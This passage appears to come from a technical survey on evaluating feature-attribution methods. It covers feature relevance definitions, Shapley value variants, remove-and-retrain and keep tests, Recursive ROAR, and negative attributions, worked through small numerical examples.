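Adding X4 to any of the other subsets makes no difference either, so the complete set is X1, X2 and X3. The terms "strong" and "weak" describe whether a feature can be replaced, not how much information it carries about the label. X1 is weakly relevant but carries 0.531 bits about the label, while X3 carries 0.119 bits.

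Adding X3 does not raise the highest possible accuracy. The most accurate classifier always picks the more probable label. When X1 is 1, that label is 1 whether X3 makes its probability 95.5% or 79.4%, and the case of X1 = 0 is symmetric. The best guess therefore always matches X1, and it is right 90% of the time with or without X3. X3 does add information about the label, because X1 and X3 together carry 0.575 bits, which is more than X1 carries alone.

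A set of features is sufficient if a model can predict the label from it as well as from the whole input. By accuracy, which the retraining tests measure, either X1 or its copy X2 is sufficient alone. Someone who needs correct probabilities, such as a doctor weighing a risky treatment, needs X3 as well as one of the copies.

Kohavi and John overlooked this difference when they explained their definition in words. They wrote that removing a strongly relevant feature reduces prediction accuracy and that the best classifier must use all such features. *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time* (Nilsson, Peña and colleagues, 2007) corrected them with an even simpler example. A single feature $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and the label is positive with probability $x/2$. The feature is strongly relevant, but the probability never exceeds one half, so the most accurate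 classifier always predicts "negative" without using $x$.

### The smallest sufficient set and the complete set

Nilsson and colleagues distinguish two problems that researchers had often confused. The minimal-optimal problem is to find the smallest set of features that allows the best classification. The all-relevant problem is to find all the relevant features. In the example, the solution to the first is either X1 or X2, and the solution to the second is X1, X2 and X3.

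X1 and X2 are tied only because X2 is an exact copy of X1. If X2 differed from X1 at random in one case out of a thousand, X1 would become strongly relevant, X2 would stay weakly relevant, and X1 would be the only smallest sufficient set. Nilsson and colleagues prove that when every combination of feature values can occur and ties between labels have probability zero, the smallest set is unique and contains only strongly relevant features. They argue that most real data meet these conditions because measurements are noisy.

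Kursa and Rudnicki (2011), in *The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest*, explain why someone might want to find every relevant feature. A diagnostic test for cancer needs only a small set of genes, but a biologist who wants to understand the disease needs all the genes involved. They also point out that a dataset may have no strongly relevant features. For example, Madelon, an artificial dataset from a 2003 competition, has 20 relevant features. Five are coordinates of a point, and the other fifteen are combinations of those coordinates. Any one of the 20 can be deleted without loss, because the others determine it.

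The complete set is much harder to find than the smallest sufficient set. With enough data that meet the conditions above, finding the smallest sufficient set takes only one check per feature, which is whether deleting the feature lowers the best achievable accuracy. For the complete set, Nilsson and colleagues prove that for any feature and any subset of the others, some data distribution makes the feature informative alongside exactly that subset and no other. Showing that a feature is irrelevant may therefore require trying every subset, and for one pixel of a 784-pixel MNIST image there are $2^{783}$ of them. Faster methods exist for data that meet further assumptions, which exclude cases like XOR.

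In practice researchers use approximations such as Boruta, a method by Kursa and Rudnicki. Boruta adds shuffled copies of the real features to the data, trains a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), and keeps the features that are repeatedly more important than the best shuffled copy. Kursa and Rudnicki applied it to the activity of 3,051 genes in 38 leukaemia patients, for which the original study had listed 50 genes. Boruta found 82 genes with 500 trees and 261 with 100,000 trees. When they added 1,000 shuffled genes as a control, Boruta selected none of them in fifteen runs. Most of the extra genes are therefore probably relevant, and the list of 82 was far from complete. The last doubling of the number of trees added only five genes, which suggests that the search was near its limit, but a weakness of random forests could also cause this levelling off.

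### Features the model uses

All these definitions concern the task, meaning the relation between features and label in the data, whereas an explainer is supposed to describe a model. Nilsson and colleagues separately define a feature as relevant to a classifier if replacing its value with one drawn independently from the same distribution can change the classifier's output. If a model outputs X1 and ignores everything else, only X1 is relevant to it, although three features are relevant to the task.

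Cai and colleagues note that machine-learning theory doesn't guarantee that a trained model will use all relevant features. The model may fit the data poorly or leave out features that duplicate others. Which duplicate it uses can depend on chance during training. Caraker and colleagues report that in 68% of 77 public datasets, the importance ranking of some features was unstable when they retrained the model with different random seeds.

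A model can also use features that are irrelevant to the task. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann et al., 2024) describes a model that outputs the difference between two identical columns of noise. Before shuffling, the output is always zero. Shuffling one column stops the two from cancelling and raises the mean squared error from 1 to 3. By this measure the column is important to the model, although it contains no information about the label.

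### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about which kind of relevance an attribution should show, and the dispute has centred on Shapley values. This method from game theory reveals the features of an input one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each feature its average effect on the model's output. To compute it, one needs a value for the output when only a set $S$ of features is known. There are two main ways to fill in the rest:

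$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features. The marginal version draws their values from the dataset regardless of the known features' values, while the conditional version draws them only from examples that share those values.

When X1, X2 and X3 are all 1, the model that outputs X1 gives 1. Its average output is 0.5, so the scores must sum to the difference, 0.5.

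| Version | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.053 | 0 |

The conditional version gives X2 as much credit as X1, because anyone who sees X2 knows X1 and hence the output. X3 gets a little credit because it agrees with X1 66% of the time.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use the same case of two identical bits to argue against the conditional version. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, so the effect of an input is what happens to the output when someone sets that input and leaves the others alone. Setting X2 has no effect on this model's output, so X2 should get a score of zero.

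Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend the conditional version. The marginal version has the same fault as deletion without retraining, because it runs the model on unfamiliar inputs, such as X1 = 1 with X2 = 0. It can also hide what a model relies on. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data and had similar conditional scores, but the marginal score for sex dropped to zero after fine-tuning. Similarly, in the four-feature example, a model that outputs X1 and one that outputs X2 give the same outputs on real data but have opposite marginal scores.

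Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loan data and let hypothetical applicants change their highest-scored features to the average value. The predicted risk of default fell much more when applicants used marginal scores, because conditional scores led some of them to change features that the model did not use. In a second experiment, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional scores found more of the 40 genes when the model was a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Marginal scores also improved when they switched to an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

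Chen and colleagues' position fits the evidence best. If the purpose is to explain a model that ignores X2, then X2 should score zero, however informative it is about the label. Frye and colleagues' objection matters most when nobody can read off what the model uses, as with a large neural network, because the marginal scores then depend on the model's behaviour on impossible inputs. It matters less in this example because the model's formula is known. An explainer that gives X2 a score of zero describes the model correctly but leaves out a feature that is relevant to the task. It could therefore do worse on a removal test, since a new model can learn from X2.

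Conditional scores do not reliably identify the complete set either. In the example, the three relevant features are the only ones with positive scores, but X3 has a positive score because it helps predict the model's output, not the label. If X3 helped predict the label but were independent of the features the model uses, its conditional score would be zero. The scores fully reflect the task only if the model does. Frye and colleagues show that for a perfect model, the conditional value of a set of features is the true probability of the label given those features. They checked this on survey data about drug use by training a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature agreed with the conditional scores of a single forest trained on all ten.

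The choice remains open in current work. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) uses the conditional version for questions about which features carry information. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions from data and predictions without access to the model, so its scores can only be true to the data.

### One input and the whole dataset

The definitions of strong and weak relevance apply to a whole dataset, whereas an explainer scores the features of one input at a time. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) combines this distinction with the one between model and world, and gives a typical user for each combination.

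| | To understand a model | To understand the world |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | an engineer looking for bugs | a scientist looking for genes related to a disease |
| One case | a customer refused credit | a patient whose scan may show a tumour |

Explainers such as Integrated Gradients are made for the customer's situation, but finding all task-relevant features is closer to the scientist's. For that situation, Catav and colleagues propose scoring a feature by the most it adds to the predictive power of any subset of the other features. If mutual information is the measure of predictive power, the score is positive exactly when the feature is strongly or weakly relevant. X1 and X2 would each score 0.531 bits, X3 0.119 bits and X4 zero. Adding a copy of a feature does not lower its score. Computing the scores directly takes time exponential in the number of features.

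Relevance to a single prediction needs its own definition. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) defines it using sets of features whose values guarantee the model's prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one such set from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee, and necessary if it belongs to all of them. Suppose a model outputs 1 when A and B are both 1 or when C is 1. If all eight inputs are equally common and the model is always right, all three features are strongly relevant to the task. But for the input A = 0, B = 0, C = 1, the value of C alone guarantees the output, so A and B are irrelevant to that prediction.

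The dataset definition is of little use for photographs. A bird can appear anywhere in the frame, so a complete set would probably include almost every pixel position. One can narrow the definition to a single photograph by counting a pixel as relevant if its value there changes the probability of the label, given the values of some subset of the other pixels. The complete set may still be very large, because water or sky in the background makes some species more likely than others. An explainer that marks only the bird's head might then give a sufficient set that leaves out most of the relevant pixels.

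## What each test detects when features overlap or interact

An explainer that marks only a bird's head can do well in the keep test. The removal test can reveal that it left out the wing and the tail, because a model retrained without the head will learn from them. The removal test can miss such an omission when features reveal the label only in combination, but the keep test can detect it. Small examples with known answers show both effects, and also that an explainer can pass both tests and still miss a relevant feature.

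### Two questions and two formulas

Cai and colleagues associate the removal test with a question about all task-relevant features, and the keep test with the question "Does the tested explanation method correctly identify influential features for model decisions?" They prefer the keep test because its question does not require assuming that the model has learned everything in the data.

Let $S$ be the set of highest-scored features, $R$ the remaining features and $N$ the full set. If retraining is perfect, the good results are

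$$\text{removal: } I(R;Y) \approx 0 \qquad\qquad \text{keep: } I(S;Y) \approx I(N;Y)$$

According to Cai and colleagues, the residual information $I(R;Y)$ can stay high because the model did not use every relevant feature, redundant ones in particular, or because features left behind have negative scores.

Both tests measure information only indirectly, through accuracy. Song and colleagues treat removal accuracy as a stand-in for $I(R;Y)$, because more information about the label generally allows higher accuracy. But accuracy doesn't always rise with information. In the four-feature example above, X3 adds information about the label beyond what X1 provides, without raising the best possible accuracy.

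The two quantities also need not add up to the total. The exact relation is

$$I(S;Y) + I(R;Y) = I(N;Y) + I(S;R) - I(S;R \mid Y)$$

If the left side exceeds $I(N;Y)$, the two sets duplicate some information about the label. If it is smaller, some of the information is available only to a model that sees both sets. Results on photographs often look like duplication. On Food 101, for example, the 10% of pixels that plain SmoothGrad ranked highest and the 10% it ranked lowest were each nearly sufficient on their own. This is possible only if they share much of their information, or if the masks themselves reveal the class.

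### The same pair without retraining

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two measures without retraining mentioned earlier, form a similar pair. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They call such a passage a rationale. If $m(x)_j$ is the model's probability for its predicted class $j$ on text $x$, and $r$ is the rationale, the measures are

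$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness corresponds to the removal test, and a high value is good. Sufficiency corresponds to the keep test, and a low value is good despite the name, because it means the rationale alone supports the prediction almost as well as the whole text. For explainers that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

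The same distinction affects human rationales. Someone who marks evidence that a film review is positive may stop after one clear sentence, which is sufficient but leaves out other praise. DeYoung and colleagues therefore had annotators mark all the evidence in parts of three datasets.

Among attention weights, gradients and LIME, LIME had the best comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency on six of the seven datasets. These two measures therefore mostly gave the same winner, whereas the keep and removal tests on photographs ranked explainers in nearly opposite orders. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because LIME computes its scores by deleting words and measuring how the same model's output changes, which gives it an advantage in any test that does the same. Deleting words also gives the model unfamiliar inputs, which affect both measures.

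Without retraining, a copy that the model ignores does not affect the result. Suppose the model outputs X1 and deleted features are replaced with their average, 0.5. When X1 is 1, deleting it lowers the output to 0.5, and keeping only X1 leaves the output at 1. Adding the copy, X2, to the selected set changes neither number. Retraining changes the result because the new model can use X2.

### A missed copy

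In the four-feature example, X1 matches the label 90% of the time, X2 is a copy of X1, X3 matches the label 70% of the time, and X4 is noise. Suppose one explainer ranks the features X1, X2, X3, X4 and another ranks them X1, X4, X3, X2, placing the copy below the noise. The table gives the best accuracy, in percent, that a retrained model can reach. The random column averages this accuracy over all choices of the same number of features.

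| Test | X1, X2, X3, X4 | X1, X4, X3, X2 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep top 1 | 90 | 90 | 75 |
| Keep top 2 | 90 | 90 | 86.7 |
| Keep top 3 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Delete top 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Delete top 2 | 70 | 90 | 86.7 |
| Delete top 3 | 50 | 90 | 75 |

The keep test gives the two rankings identical results however many features are kept. Measuring information instead of accuracy would not distinguish them either, since X1 with its copy and X1 with noise both carry 0.531 bits about the label. The removal test separates the rankings once two features are removed. Deleting X1 and X2 leaves only X3 and noise, so accuracy falls to 70%. Deleting X1 and X4 leaves the copy of X1 in place, so accuracy stays at 90%, a worse result for the ranking than random deletion gives.

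The first deletion is uninformative in both cases. X1 carries as much information as any feature in the data, yet deleting it does not change accuracy. Hooker and colleagues recognised this problem and gave two explanations for accuracy that stays high after a removal. Either the original model could not use the deleted feature, in which case they consider the test to be working as intended, or another feature contains the same information. To detect duplicates, they repeat the test with several fractions of the features removed and expect accuracy to fall sharply once the last copy is gone.

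This remedy works if the explainer ranks all the copies fairly high. If the ranking is X1, X2, X3, X4, accuracy falls at the second deletion. If it is X1, X4, X3, X2, accuracy doesn't fall until the fourth, when no features are left and accuracy is 50% under any ranking.

### When the model ignores the copy

The removal test can penalise an explainer for leaving out X2 even when the model never used it, so penalising missed relevant features is not always an advantage over the keep test. For the model that outputs X1, the marginal Shapley values of the other three features are all zero, so both rankings in the table describe this model equally well. Their removal accuracies still differ by 20 points after two deletions and 40 after three, and the difference depends only on how the tester breaks the ties.

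A correct explainer can even do worse than random scores in the removal test, where lower accuracy after retraining counts as better. Suppose a model computes the exact probability of the label from X1 and X3 and ignores X2. No model could predict better from these data. A faithful explainer ranks X1 first and X3 second by magnitude. When those two are deleted, the model retrained on X2 is right 90% of the time, compared with 86.7% after random deletion. In the keep test, the same explainer beats random selection by 15 points with one feature kept and by 3.3 points with two.

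Song and colleagues prove a related result with two random bits, where the label equals the first bit. Some models treat the first bit as important and others the second, and a faithful explainer reports which. Deleting the top-ranked bit therefore leaves the label information intact for models that treat the second bit as important. If the tester instead ranks the first bit highest for every model, the deletion always removes the label information. This improves the removal result, even though the new ranking contains no information about the model.

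Cai and colleagues see this gap between the model and the data as a reason to prefer the keep test. In their view it shifts the focus towards the model's behaviour, but it does so only in part. For the model that outputs X1, an explainer could give the worst possible ranking, with X2 first and X1 last. Keep accuracy would still be 90% however many features were kept, because X2 is a copy of X1 and predicts the label just as well. High keep accuracy shows that the selected features are informative about the label, but not that the model relied on them.

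Hooker and colleagues describe the problem themselves for one class of models. A decision stump, a decision tree with a single split, ignores most of its inputs. If the data contain redundant features, they write, a random ranking can appear to beat the best possible one. As a remedy, they suggest either masking the ignored inputs before retraining, so the new model cannot use them, or recomputing the scores after each retraining.

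They did neither for their image networks. Recomputing the scores took too much computation at that scale, and they considered it unnecessary for linear models and deep networks, where every feature can contribute to a prediction. That argument is weak because a network that can use a feature may still give it almost no weight. Later experiments on text showed that recomputing the scores can change the result for deep networks too.

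### Recomputing the scores after each deletion

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, turned this remedy into a method called Recursive ROAR. Their example is a short film review with the words "great" and "liked". If a model relies on "great" alone, a faithful explainer gives "liked" a low score. Ordinary remove-and-retrain therefore leaves "liked" in the review during the first deletions, and the new model can still recognise the review as positive.

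1. Train a model, score the words of every text, and replace the top 10% with a mask token.
2. Train a new model on the masked texts and use it to score the words that remain.
3. Mask the next 10% according to the new scores, leaving the earlier masks in place.
4. Repeat until every word is masked, and compare the performance at each step with that of models trained on randomly masked texts.

Once "great" is gone, the new model has to rely on "liked", so a faithful explainer now gives "liked" a high score and the tester deletes it next. In the four-feature example, the retrained model likewise uses X2 once X1 is gone, then X3 once X2 is gone. The deletions follow the order X1, X2, X3, X4, which gives the best removal results in the table, even though the first model ignored the copy.

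Madsen and colleagues first tried the method on Hooker and colleagues' artificial data with 16 features, using the weights of a linear model as scores. Recursive ROAR produced the same curve as the true ranking, while ordinary remove-and-retrain did worse. They then tested real and synthetic text tasks and summarised each curve in one number, the relative area between curves (RACU):

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int \big(b(t) - p(t)\big)\,dt}{\int \big(b(t) - b(1)\big)\,dt}$$

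Here $t$ is the fraction of words masked, $p$ is performance under the explainer's ranking, $b$ is performance under random masking, and $b(1)$ is performance with everything masked. A score of 100% means the first deletion destroys all the information, and a negative score means the explainer did worse overall than random masking.

The table gives the scores in percent for an LSTM, which is a recurrent network, and RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. The LSTM has an attention layer whose weights also serve as an explainer. Anemia and Diabetes contain hospital records, and IMDB and SST contain film reviews. In SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The three bAbI tasks consist of artificial questions whose answers depend on one, two or three sentences.

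| Dataset | LSTM, attention | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
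| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No explainer is best in every case, and the same explainer can do well with one model and badly with the other. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients scored −13.9% with the LSTM and 56.7% with RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the task and the model, so nobody can recommend one explainer in general. They also note that Integrated Gradients takes about 50 times as much computation as the gradient, which its results rarely justify.

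Recomputing the scores makes the clearest difference on the Diabetes records, which average over 2,200 words and word fragments and contain many repetitions. In ordinary remove-and-retrain, the gradient was not distinguishable from random masking on this dataset. With recomputed scores, it was clearly better than random for both models. The poor result in the ordinary test therefore came from redundancy in the data. Both models were deep networks, for which Hooker and colleagues had thought recomputing unnecessary. These results don't establish that redundancy also explains the poor results on photographs, because none of these studies tested recomputing on images.

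Recomputing the attributions after each step is less effective when the steps are large. If the tester masks 10% of a long text at once, the attributions aren't updated until dozens of words are gone, and some of those deletions are wasted. Madsen and colleagues checked this by masking one token (a word or part of one) at a time, up to ten. For RoBERTa on bAbI-3, with tokens ranked by the gradient, accuracy fell to about 30% after ten tokens were masked one at a time, but only to about 65% after 10% of the tokens, roughly 30, were masked at once. They could not mask every token one at a time because each step requires a new model.

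Madsen and colleagues consider a result no better than random inconclusive in the ordinary removal test, since either a bad explainer or redundancy could cause it. In Recursive ROAR, they take the same result as evidence against the explainer. This inference is less secure than they suggest, because some redundancy may remain with steps of 10%. A score well above zero is easier to interpret.

Salih (2025), in *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features*, removed features one at a time, on tables small enough to allow it. Salih trained a logistic regression, removed the feature with the highest SHAP score (an estimate of its Shapley value), retrained, and recomputed the scores. In simulated data with 20 features, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, started at 0.7899, stayed exactly the same through the first two removals, and dropped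 to 0.7539 after the third. This would happen if two features were exact combinations of the others, and the software that generated the data creates two such features by default. Removing a redundant feature still doesn't lower performance when the scores are recomputed; recomputing only helps the tester reach the remaining copies sooner.

Salih also reports that performance sometimes rises after a removal and suggests that the remaining features may work better without the deleted one. The largest rise was in health data with equal numbers of people with and without diabetes, where F1 went from 0.5164 to 0.6716 when only a few features were left. This rise need not reflect better predictions, because a model that predicts diabetes for everyone in such a sample scores 0.667. Salih used the same data for training and testing and did not include random deletion as a control.

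Later work on text still recomputes the attributions at each step but no longer retrains the model. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) object that retraining takes a lot of computation, can leak the correct label and produces a different model from the one of interest. They fine-tune RoBERTa once, on batches in which half the texts are intact and the other half have a random share of their words masked. The same model can then handle masked text at every step of the test. Its performance on intact text did not drop on any of 16 datasets.

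Explainers scored higher on the model trained with random masking than in Recursive ROAR. The gradient's score rose from 26.1% to 40.4% on SST and from 57.8% to 96.3% on bAbI-2. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar call the comparison imperfect because the models differ. Random masking probably also changes which features a model uses. If "great" is often missing from the training texts, the model can predict better by also learning from "liked", so it should be less likely to ignore words that carry the same information.

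### Features that matter only together

Copies of an important feature keep removal accuracy high even when the explainer has found that feature. Interacting features can have the opposite effect. In Kohavi and John's XOR example, reduced to three bits, A and B together determine the label and C is noise. A model is always right if it sees both A and B, but does no better than chance if it sees only one of them.

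Suppose an explainer ranks A first but puts the noise bit C above B. Deleting A leaves B and C, and removal accuracy falls to 50%, which counts as complete success on this test. Random deletion averages 66.7%, because it sometimes removes C and leaves the pair intact. The correct ranking A, B, C also gives 50%. Removing either member of the pair destroys the information, so the removal test cannot show whether the explainer found the other.

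The keep test can separate the ranking A, B, C from the ranking A, C, B. With two features kept, the first gives 100% accuracy and the second gives 50%. This is the reverse of the example with the missed copy, where only the removal test separated the rankings. Running both tests can therefore catch errors that one test alone would miss.

If we add D, a copy of B, the relevant features are A, B and D, because D is as useful as B when combined with A. Keeping only A and B gives 100% accuracy, and deleting them leaves C and D, which give 50%. The set of A and B therefore gets a perfect result on both tests even though it omits D. Testing more fractions would not reveal the omission, since the rankings A, B, C, D and A, B, D, C have the same keep accuracy and the same removal accuracy at every size. More data or better training would not reveal it either, because these are the best accuracies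 any model could achieve.

The general reason follows from the definition of relevance. A set $S$ is complete exactly when the remaining features $R$ satisfy

$$I(R;Y \mid T) = 0 \quad \text{for every subset } T \text{ of } S$$

The leftover features must add nothing once $T$ is known, whichever subset of $S$ we choose as $T$. A perfect removal result shows that the leftovers are useless on their own, which establishes the condition only when $T$ is empty. A perfect keep result, measured in information, establishes it only when $T$ is all of $S$. For the set containing A and B, that leaves two subsets to check, A alone and B alone.

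| Features already known | What C and D add about the label | Test that checks this |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 bits | removal |
| A | 1 bit | neither |
| B | 0 bits | neither |
| A and B | 0 bits | keep |

D is relevant because of the second row, which neither test covers. The two tests check only two of the $2^{78}$ subsets of a set of 78 features, which is about a tenth of the pixels in an MNIST image.

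Recursive ROAR, which recomputes the scores after each deletion, can find a copy of a deleted feature, but it does not solve this problem. Once the tester deletes A, no combination of the remaining features predicts the label, so the next model learns nothing and its scores are arbitrary.

The removal test alone would be enough if every relevant feature were informative by itself. Accuracy at chance would then suggest that no relevant feature remained, except any too weakly informative to change the best guess. Each relevant feature is informative by itself in the four-feature example, but this is doubtful for photographs, where a single pixel gives little information about the class without its neighbours. Removal results on photographs are also far from chance. The lowest accuracy that Hooker and colleagues report on ImageNet is 10.41%, about a hundred times the 0.1% expected from guessing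 among a thousand classes.

Hooker and colleagues' artificial data contain a less contrived case than XOR. The twelve features they call uninformative help to cancel the shared noise. Adding one of the twelve to the first feature therefore predicts the label much better than the first feature alone, so the twelve are relevant by Kohavi and John's definition. Yet the four features with the signal pass both tests without the twelve.

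## Features with negative scores

Redundant features are one reason accuracy can stay high after the tester deletes a good explainer's top features. Cai and colleagues point to another, which they call the sign issue. A tester who deletes from the top of a signed ranking removes features with negative scores last, even though some of them carry a lot of information about the class. They think this is the main reason the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did worse than random deletion in 2019. They propose two remedies, the keep test and a removal test that ranks features by the magnitude of their scores.

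### Evidence for a rival class

A handwritten 7 has a long downward stroke. Few digits have one, so the stroke is evidence for a 7, but it is stronger evidence for a 1. An explainer that scores pixels for the class 7 may give the stroke a negative score, so it remains after the tester deletes the top 90% of pixels. Cai and colleagues show MNIST examples where what is left of a 7 looks like a 1 and what is left of a 9 looks like a 4.

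They define such features as follows. Let $y$ stand for membership of one class, yes or no, and $y^*$ for membership of a rival class. Two sets of features with no member in common, $S_1$ and $S_2$, are the primary and secondary evidence for $y$ if

$$I(S_1;y) > I(S_2;y) \gg 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(S_2;y^*) > I(S_2;y)$$

Secondary evidence is thus informative about the class, but less so than the primary evidence, and it is more informative about the rival. Their first theorem concerns the information after deletion from the top, marked with a tilde:

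$$\tilde I(S_2;y) > I(S_2;y) \gg 0$$

Secondary evidence for $y$ becomes stronger evidence than it was in the intact data. The tester deletes the same feature from images of the rival class because it has a high positive score there. The feature then remains only in images of $y$, so its presence identifies the class.

Suppose each of the ten digits makes up 10% of the images. The stroke appears in 15% of all images, and 40% of those are 7s and the rest are 1s. It therefore appears in 60% of the 7s and 90% of the 1s. The probability that an image is a 7 is 40% if it has the stroke and 4.7% if it doesn't, so knowing whether the stroke is present gives 0.091 bits of information about whether the image is a 7. If the tester then deletes the stroke from every 1 and leaves it in the 7s, every image with the stroke is a 7, and the information rises to 0.230 bits.

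The table extends the example to other ways of deleting the stroke. All figures are in bits.

| Treatment of the stroke | Is it a 7? | Is it a 1? | Which of the ten digits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.091 | 0.245 | 0.466 |
| Removal test, signed ranking: deleted from the 1s | 0.230 | 0.009 | 0.230 |
| Keep test, signed ranking: deleted from the 7s | 0.014 | 0.390 | 0.390 |
| Removal test, magnitude ranking: deleted from both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
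| Random deletion from 90% of images | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.036 |

Deletion by a signed ranking leaves 0.230 bits of information about the digit, compared with 0.036 after random deletion, so an explainer can do worse than the random baseline because it gave the stroke a negative score in the 7s. The gap would be smaller for a real stroke, which covers many pixels. Random deletion would leave about a tenth of them in each image, perhaps enough for a network to recognise the stroke.

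The last column shows that the stroke's information about the whole label falls by half, because the stroke no longer helps to identify the 1s, even though it becomes more informative about the 7s. A retrained network has to tell all ten digits apart, so the theorem does not predict that the network's accuracy will rise. The theorem does explain why a good deal of information can remain.

The keep test also has this effect. In a 7 the stroke has a negative score and the tester deletes it, while in a 1 it has a high score and the tester keeps it. The stroke becomes a certain sign of a 1, and its information about that class rises from 0.245 to 0.390 bits. Both tests sort the images by class because the explainer scores each image for the class the model predicts. This counts against the explainer in the removal test but in its favour in the keep test. Cai and colleagues discuss only the effect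 on the removal test.

### Two weak steps in the proof

Here $\gamma$ is the share of images in the class and $p$ is the share with the feature. The proof assumes $p > \gamma$ on the grounds that the feature occurs in more than one class, but such a feature can still be rarer than the class. If only 24% of the 7s and 36% of the 1s had the stroke, it would appear in 6% of images, fewer than the 10% that are 7s. The theorem's conclusion still holds in this example, as the information about the 7s rises from 0.030 to 0.084 bits.

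The proof also replaces one part of the expression with a first-order approximation and gives no bound on the error. In the main example, the proof requires this part to be negative. Its approximate value is −0.007 bits, but its exact value is +0.006. The conclusion still holds because the rest of the expression is much larger. The gain in information is 0.153 bits with the approximation and 0.140 bits without it.

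A short calculation avoids both steps. Let $a$ be the share of all images that belong to the class and have the feature, and $d$ the share that have the feature but belong to other classes. With $a$ fixed, the information changes with $d$ at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dd} = -\log_2 \frac{(1-\gamma-d)(a+d)}{d\,(1-a-d)}$$

This rate is negative whenever $a/\gamma > d/(1-\gamma)$, that is, when the feature is more common inside the class than outside it. In the example, 60% of the 7s have the stroke, compared with 10% of the other digits. Deleting such a feature from other classes always raises the information about this class. If the feature is rarer inside the class than outside, deletion can lower the information. The theorem therefore holds for the cases that matter, though not for the reason given in the proof.

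It also assumes that secondary evidence gets a negative score. Secondary evidence is defined in terms of information in the data, and Cai and colleagues say only that it can lead to negative scores in a model.

### Helpful features with negative scores

In many photographs, pixels on the object itself have negative scores. Cai and colleagues argue that this does not necessarily mean the explainer is faulty. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, a feature can raise the logit of the correct class and still lower its probability, if it raises the logits of rival classes more.

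Let $\xi_i^{o_y}$ be the true contribution of feature $i$ to the logit $o_y$ of class $y$. The feature is a weak positive contributor to $y$ if

$$1 < \exp\big(\xi_i^{o_y}\big) < \mathbb{E}_{y^*\neq y}\Big[\exp\big(\xi_i^{o_{y^*}}\big)\Big]$$

The first inequality means that the feature raises the logit of $y$. The second means that it raises the rivals' logits by more on average, with each rival weighted by its probability when the feature is absent. By the second theorem, such a feature has a negative attribution for the final probability of $y$.

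Suppose a model chooses between 7, 1 and 4, and without the stroke all three logits are 0, so each class has a probability of 33.3%. The stroke adds 1 to the logit of 7, 2 to the logit of 1 and nothing to the logit of 4. Then $e^1 \approx 2.72$ lies between 1 and the rivals' average, $(e^2 + e^0)/2 \approx 4.19$. With the stroke, the probability of a 7 is

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^2+e^0} \approx 24.5\%$$

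The general proof takes one more line. If $f_y$ is the probability of $y$ without the feature, adding the feature multiplies it by

$$\frac{\exp(\xi_i^{o_y})}{f_y\exp(\xi_i^{o_y}) + (1-f_y)\,\mathbb{E}_{y^*\neq y}\big[\exp(\xi_i^{o_{y^*}})\big]}$$

which is less than 1 exactly when the second inequality holds.

This proof needs no approximation, but the result depends on which output the explainer explains. An explainer of the logit would give the stroke a positive score. Song and colleagues, for instance, define their explainers on the values before softmax, so their scores cannot be negative for this reason.

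The theorem also concerns true contributions, meaning how much the output changes when a feature is present instead of absent. Integrated Gradients is meant to estimate something like this, but the plain gradient is not. The gradient's sign can depend on lighting, as with the white ball and the dark ball, so a large negative score often means only that the pixel would help more if it were darker. Deleting the highest-scoring pixels first leaves important pixels in place here too, but they aren't necessarily evidence for a rival class.

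### Both tests on three small datasets

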